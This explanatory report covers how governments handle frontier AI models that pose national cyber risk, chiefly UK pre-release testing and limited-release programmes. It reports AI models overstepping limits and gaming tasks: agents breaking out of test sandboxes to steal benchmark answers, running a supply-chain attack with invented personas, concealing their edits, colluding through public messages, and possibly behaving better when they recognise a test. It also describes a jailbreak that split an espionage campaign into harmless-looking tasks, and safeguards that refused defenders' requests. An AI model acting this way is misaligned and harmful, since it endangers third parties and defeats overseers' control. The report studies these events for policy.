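# How governments respond when a frontier AI model poses a national cyber risk: working with developers or regulating them

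## How an AI model can become a national cyber risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, train these models and decide how to release them. Since April 2026, the strongest models have been good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to make governments worry about the security of banks, power supplies, hospitals and the state's own computers. Governments have responded by working with developers, through voluntary tests and private requests, and by using law, through orders, statutory duties and powers over the organisations that run AI in their services. How well these measures work depends a good deal on how the harm would come about.

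### Flaws, fixes and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Many vulnerabilities never become exploits, because developing a reliable exploit takes skill and time. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The software's maker has to write the patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it, usually after checking that it breaks nothing else. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a law firm briefing, defines a zero-day as a weakness that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Victims of a zero-day attack may therefore have no patch to install.

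A serious intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker enters through one machine, collects passwords and digital keys, uses them to reach other machines, and steals or damages what is there. Each step used to need a skilled person, and the shortage of such people limited the number of serious attacks.

AI agents loosen that limit. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action. An agent can therefore scan a network, read the output and continue, where a chatbot can only explain how to run the scan. Woodward and Rogoyski observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that until 2025, criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants, to improve phishing emails, write malware faster and translate text.

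Defenders can use the same abilities, since finding a flaw by reading code is the same work for them as for attackers. A government that suppressed these abilities would therefore take them from defenders too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about, and the maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it.

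### What "national scale" means

Most cyber attacks, including many that officials take seriously, fall well short of a national emergency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads the country's defence against cyber threats, counted a record 204 "nationally significant" attacks in its October 2025 annual report, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and, by some estimates, cost £32.7 million. Both figures come from the British government's November 2025 publication *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks*, which also estimates that significant attacks cost the economy about £14.7 billion a year.

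The same announcement also says that an attack on critical national infrastructure could raise government borrowing by over £30 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. This is an estimate of extra public borrowing, though people often quote it as the cost of such an attack. It comes from a scenario that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, built in 2022. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) explains that the scenario assumes an attack severe enough to cause a short, sharp recession, with GDP falling by 1.6% in the year of the attack. Roughly half of the extra borrowing comes from emergency spending and repairs, and half from wider economic effects such as lost tax. A small effect continues into the following year.

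The scenario predates today's models and makes no assumptions about AI, but it offers a useful measure of a national-scale event, which is one large enough to show up in the national accounts. None of the cases below came close to that scale. They matter because each shows a mechanism that could reach it if the target were more critical or the attacker less careful.

### Misuse: the espionage campaign of 2025

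In mid-September 2025 the American AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its Claude models. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

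The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It broke each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked like routine security work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. This was a jailbreak, a way to get help that a model's safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, should block. Claude then mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

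People chose the targets and approved a few decisive steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation or deciding what to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human reviewer for two to ten minutes. Overall, Anthropic estimates the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

That estimate should be treated with some caution because it comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and is based on that company's own view of Claude's activity. It also measures Claude's share of the labour rather than the attackers' success. About thirty attempts led to only a handful of break-ins, a modest result for a state-backed group. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. They mostly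 used ordinary open-source tools.

The change was in how much work a few people could direct at once. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several every second. Governments worry less about capable states getting faster than about weaker groups approaching the abilities of capable states. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give a wider range of state and non-state actors the ability to break into systems.

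Anthropic took about ten days to investigate and ban the accounts. It could do this because Claude runs on servers where the company can see how people use it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it privately, so nobody can monitor and ban its users in the same way. By July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 could complete a simulated corporate intrusion about once in ten attempts.

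### Loss of control: OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker's log, described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), contained more than 17,000 events. The company did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

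The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models carry out advanced exploitation. OpenAI ran several models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters it applies to public versions. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only a restricted channel for installing software packages.

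The models found a zero-day in the software that ran that channel, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face was likely to have them, and the models used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to reach its production database and take the solutions. OpenAI says the models did this because they were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

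The incident did little damage, but it affected more than one company. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download. OpenAI later reported that its models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had also accessed its systems, as Fortune (2026) confirmed.

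When Hugging Face's defenders tried to use commercial AI models to read the attack logs, the models unexpectedly blocked their requests because the safeguards did not distinguish between investigating an attack and carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Rules that make models refuse more often can hinder defenders in the same way.

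Much of the press described the models as having "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts blame away from the people who chose to weaken the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment properly. They are right about responsibility, but they also argue that the models did what OpenAI had instructed them to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system. That seems to read the instructions too broadly, because the exercise was to solve the benchmark's problems, not to break into another company and copy the answers. In the sense that matters for policy, loss of control means that an agent acts beyond its instructions and its operator cannot adequately monitor or stop it. This can happen without any malice on the model's part, as it did for a while in July 2026.

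OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, and it deactivated the model after the incident. This matters for the choice between instruments because a government that examined models only before public release would have had no reason to examine this one. Woodward and Rogoyski argue more generally that regulators focus on the terms of public release, while the July failure lay in how a developer ran and contained a model in-house.

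### The patching gap: weaknesses found faster than people fix them

National harm could also build up from a backlog of unpatched flaws, without any single major attacker. Organisations were already slow to patch. The median time to full patching had risen to 43 days, according to the law firm Clyde & Co, which draws on the 2026 edition of an annual study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack. Exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier according to Mishcon de Reya, another law firm. These figures describe the defences that AI-assisted attackers now face, but do not isolate the effect of AI.

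Some of the backlog is in government systems. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found significant resilience risks in 58 critical government systems and inadequate oversight of more than 200 older systems.

However, the cost of trying to break in is falling. In March 2026 the NCSC published figures, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, on how well publicly available models handle a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Eighteen months earlier, the best model had made almost no progress. By early 2026, the best one got through more than half of the attack, completing nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor. A full attempt cost about £65, so an attacker could run a thousand at the same time for about £65,000.

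The NCSC also found limits. The models performed much worse at tasks such as reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to see how it works) and at tasks that required managing several processes at once. Their activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect, and no public model completed the whole attack.

A model soon completed a full simulated attack. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them, had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human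 expert would need to complete it.

The NCSC's simulation mainly measures skill at running an attack, which is different from skill at discovering new flaws. Cheap attack attempts shorten the time between a flaw becoming known and somebody using it, while better discovery gives defenders more flaws to fix. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in critical software, and it gave the model first to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so that repairs could start before attackers had similar tools. Even when a flaw is found with good intentions, a maintainer has to confirm it and write the patch, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warned senior leaders that attackers could use newly found flaws at greater speed and scale than before.

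A large bank can afford AI tools to defend itself and staff to act on what those tools find, but a small hospital trust or council with old systems faces the same attackers without either. Even when a patch is available, it doesn't protect them until someone has time to install it.

### The sceptics

Some people thought the alarm of April 2026 was overblown. Two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the general public, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (reproduced by NewsX). He was answering a post from the security company Aisle, which claimed that smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of the vulnerability analysis Anthropic had presented, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal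 Newport questioned the alarm in the press, including a *New York Times* column that had treated the model as a geopolitical event.

Another reason for doubt is commercial. Developers spend enormous sums on training and depend on investors' confidence, and a model too dangerous to sell freely can impress investors. Woodward and Rogoyski take the cyber risk seriously, but they suggest that some of the companies' announcements are "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old label for marketing that relies on frightening people.

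That motive is a good reason to discount a developer's claims about its own model, but a weaker reason to doubt outside tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no model, called Claude Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Hype is also a poor explanation for the July incident, because the victim published first, without knowing that OpenAI was involved.

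If Aisle is right that cheap models can find many of the same flaws, Mythos Preview is less special and holding it back protects less. But it also means that many more people can already find those flaws. Aisle's argument therefore counts against policies that concentrate on one company's model, and does little to show that the danger is small. LeCun's later position fits this reading. In June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, he compared the move to banning the printing press and said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

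The stronger sceptical argument concerns defended networks. Clyde & Co note that AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI says its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI multiplies attacks on existing gaps but does not yet create a way into organisations that do basic security well.

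The Hugging Face intrusion casts doubt on that conclusion. The models got through the defenses of two technically capable companies using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI says they did so without access to source code. But Hugging Face's staff, with help from AI, detected and removed the intruder. One incident can't show how often defenders would manage that, or how a water company would have fared.

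### From engagement to regulation

Engagement is government influence over a developer by agreement, through voluntary testing, briefings or requests. Regulation is influence through legal duties or orders backed by penalties. These are the two ends of a range, and whether the developer can refuse a measure is a quick guide to where it falls.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. A developer that has watched this happen may not feel entirely free to decline a government request, even one that is formally voluntary. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval rights over who may use their most advanced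 systems.

Governments can use some powers without involving the developer. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would place duties on providers of essential services and their suppliers. It would also let the Technology Secretary instruct organisations such as hospital trusts and water companies to isolate a high-risk system when national security is at stake. Organisations that run an AI system in their own services, known as its operators, may therefore have to follow government instructions even if the developer disagrees.

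| Instrument | Who acts | Under what power | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (UK) | AISI | Agreement with the developer | Yes |
| Limited release to chosen organisations | The developer | Its own control over access to the model | The decision is the developer's own |
| Private request for restraint | A ministry or security agency | Persuasion | Yes, in law |
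| Review of cyber-capable models before release (US) | Federal government | Executive order of June 2026 | Yes; the review is voluntary |
| Powers over operators and their suppliers (UK) | Technology Secretary and sector regulators | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, once in force | The duties fall on other organisations |
| Standing duties on developers (EU) | European Commission | AI Act | No; breaches can bring fines |
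| Export order (US) | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | No |

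## Britain's voluntary testing of models before release

The British government gets its closest view of frontier models from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a team of scientists with no legal power over the companies that build them. AISI asks developers for models before release, assesses how much harm the models could do, and reports to the government. In April 2026 this gave Britain an early, independent look at Claude Mythos Preview. Less than five months later, Anthropic released a successor without sending it to AISI.

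### Origins and powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Its brief covered chemical and biological weapons and the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system, with some work on misinformation and bias.

In February 2025 the government renamed AISI and dropped its work on social harms. Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) that the institute would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. AISI was still looking at AI that escapes human control, although Meyer thought it no longer seemed to be. Peter Kyle, the technology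 secretary who announced the new name, told Parliament in a letter about AISI that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

AISI is a directorate of a government department and exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). The minister for AI told Parliament in October 2026 that it has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Under that approach, a health regulator would supervise AI in hospitals, but nobody would license the underlying model. Despite proposals to make access to models a legal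 duty, AISI still works by agreement.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, introduced AISI's work with the story of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has deeper expertise than those inspectors could have had, but the comparison overstates its power. The inspectors enforced factory laws that Parliament had already passed, whereas AISI has no laws to enforce.

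### How a model reaches the testers

A developer decides whether AISI gets a model, which version it gets, and how early. Anthropic has given broad access in the past. In September 2025 it said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). The researchers also had data from its classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, while trying to bypass them. Anthropic used their findings to change its defences.

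Testers leave a model's filters on when they test its safeguards, and try to get past them, but switch the filters off when they test its capability, because the filters would otherwise hide what the model can do. AISI can test without filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", as its *Incident Report* puts it, and so works with versions that ordinary customers never get.

AISI has tested cyber capabilities since 2023, when it mostly put questions to chatbots. It now uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Each challenge tests one skill at a time. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must chain dozens of steps without help.

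Early access is valuable because the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. AISI publishes some results in blog posts for a general audience, and technical reports support some of these posts. If a result concerns AISI, it can press the developer for changes, warn ministers and tell the public, but it can't delay the release, order a fix or fine anyone. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements with developers, which it had renegotiated by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

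### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The more informative test was The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. It runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

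With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The average number of steps completed is a better guide to progress because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got.

The set-up made the attack easier than a real one. AISI left the network undefended, told the model to attack, gave it a way in, and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. But the model's performance was still improving when the token budget ran out, so an attacker with more money could expect to get further.

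Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the test showed little about how it would handle the industrial equipment.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Given the sample size, the rise from three completions to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss because no model had finished that range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also did much better than older models on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Five weeks after Mythos Preview's announcement,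 both of AISI's ranges were nearly too easy to distinguish the best models. AISI had expected this and was building harder ranges with active defences.

These findings could reach ministers easily because AISI is part of the government. In public, ministers then spoke mostly about AISI's access to the models. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations besides AISI had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that this early access had helped to identify risks (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Westminster Brief also records another debate, in which the minister was asked whether the government would change its cyber security bill in response to the new vulnerabilities. The minister first praised AISI for working with all the frontier companies before deployment, then said the government would keep the bill under review.

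AISI can also raise concerns directly with the prime minister. On 29 November it wrote to Andy Burnham, whose office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. AISI warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, according to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a summary of a BBC report.

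### The July 2026 incident

AISI made one of its most important findings about loss of control largely by accident, when agents it was testing in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The agents had been acting against real targets since 25 July.

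AISI eventually counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. The worst came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which tried to solve the challenge through a supply-chain attack, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted a malicious change. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

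Some agents helped others. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with any agent working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the proposed code would install malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent used another fake account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

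Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates allow only a rough comparison because the runs affected each other and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

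AISI accepted a good share of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when testing weaker models, and was too slow to reconsider. The faulty instructions are only a partial explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

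It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. AISI's first analysis found mixed evidence. AISI and Anthropic each published a further study in October, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to greater awareness of being evaluated. Greater awareness would make pre-release testing less reliable in general, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test could pass AISI's checks and still be dangerous in use.

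AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alarm. It published an account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, and said it planned an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Ticong reported that Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

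### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before launching it on 1 September, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved partners. It shares an underlying model with the generally available Fable 5.1 but allows vetted researchers to do cyber and biological work that Fable blocks. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, reported concern about the decision in both Whitehall and AISI.

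Neither Anthropic nor the British government said much publicly. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. It did not explain why AISI, a long-standing tester, had no access. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ticong pointed out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US government review.

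On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that American officials wanted to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners. Politico treated Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying.

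Anthropic's pause in external cyber evaluations, which began only weeks earlier, could also have contributed. Nobody involved has publicly linked the two, and Anthropic's wording at launch fits the American request much better than the pause, but it isn't certain that the request came before 1 September.

A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record. AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before release, and in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out it tested Astra, which OpenAI, its developer, classed as having "critical" cyber capability. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American reviewers had finished with those models before AISI started.

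The American reasoning has some merit, because anyone who tests a powerful model early can use it to find flaws in American government software, and even a close ally is a foreign government. But if AISI has to wait for the American review to end, and the developer launches the model as soon as it does, AISI can only find problems after launch, when they are harder for the developer to fix.

AISI had just seen Mythos 5 attack strangers, so the obvious thing to check was whether Mythos 5.1 would do the same. The evidence available in early September came from Anthropic, which found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in the real world. The improvement may be real, but AISI exists to check developers' assessments of their own models.

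On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and AISI was at risk of missing out on these models too, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

### The effort to keep access

In response, the government spent several weeks working with the developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, Narayan told Parliament on 12 October. The talks ran from the King's gathering of leading AI developers at Dumfries House, in Scotland, to the United Nations General Assembly in New York, where Burnham met President Trump on 22 September.

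The day before Narayan's statement, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again share models with AISI without damaging their relations with Washington. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan said AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

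As evidence, Narayan said that AISI was already evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Reports of the American request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, however, so testing a Google model was weak evidence that those two companies had resumed. AISI's relationship with Anthropic did survive, and on 23 October the two published their studies of the July incident side by side.

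"Retain" also overstated Britain's position, since AISI had already missed at least one important release. Britain regained its place through persuasion. The public record contains no American commitment to keep it there, and another request could be made as quietly as the last one.

### What voluntary access delivers

Britain's early access to models like Mythos Preview was a considerable achievement, because the government had no legal power to demand it. The European Union had far stronger law on paper, yet Politico's reporting suggested that Brussels had little part in the early discussions about Mythos, and it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had access to the model, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission could not yet fine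 developers of such models. Still, AISI had skilled testers, whom a developer wanted because they could improve its safeguards.

The arrangement is also quick. AISI tested a new version of Mythos Preview within weeks, without needing a formal procedure. Its results gave outsiders an independent way to judge Anthropic's claims.

AISI's independence is open to question because it needs developers' permission to test their models. On the day it renamed AISI, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. Wanting both Anthropic's products and its consent to testing gives the government some incentive to soften its criticism. The July incident is good evidence against this worry, because AISI named Mythos 5 and described its conduct in embarrassing detail. However, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline the next test. There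 is no sign that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for this reason, but nothing in the arrangement would have prevented it from doing so.

The autumn also showed that AISI's access to models depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as that of the developers. The American government has power over Anthropic and OpenAI that the British government lacks. CNBC has reported that the Trump administration now decides which organisations can use the two companies' limited-release models, although the White House calls participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

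Parliament has even less to rely on. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that almost two months passed before anyone confirmed its July 2026 request to meet AISI. The committee later asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of a METR report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had given METR internal data for the study. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. He said the missing passages could help competitors, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify. White also praised Anthropic's partnership with AISI. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public but not from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

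## Limited release and the race to fix software first

A government can learn from testing how dangerous a model is, but somebody still has to repair the software that the model can break into. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its release of Claude Mythos Preview to try to give the organisations that maintain widely used software a head start on those repairs. No government ordered this, but the British government worked alongside the effort by warning businesses, guiding banks and scanning its own code.

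### How much time it buys

A software flaw is useful to an attacker only while it remains on somebody's machine. To remove it, a defender has to find it, the maker has to patch it, and users have to install the patch, all before attackers get an equally good model. Releasing a patch can make things worse for users who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

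Estimates of the time available to fix software vary. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. But by early May, security tests had already suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, though, so an attacker would have needed a jailbreak to use its full capabilities.

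The arrival of a comparable open-weight model is a firmer deadline for fixing software, because users can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If the newer gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the gap against older Claude models, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement.

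Attackers can also act before the deadline. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June that attackers would use AI to look for new flaws while defenders were still hardening existing software.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, lists eleven partners. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

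Partners could use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They could also use it for penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

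Three early finds show why Anthropic thought this urgent. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

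For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw's details, but once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can use the hash to prove that it knew them in April.

On 2 June the company announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

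Each new partner also adds another way for access to leak. The press reported unauthorised access to the preview. Anthropic did not address this in its May and June updates on the project, but it said in June that new organisations would have to meet its security requirements before using the model.

### OpenAI's tiers

In April, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model tuned for defensive work, to thousands of developers, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a few companies, as Neowin noted. On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, as it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

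OpenAI's Daybreak programme had three levels, according to CyberScoop. Businesses and developers could use standard GPT-5.5. Security professionals could apply for a version suited to tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches. The most capable level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work under controlled conditions. OpenAI decided who qualified based on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely.

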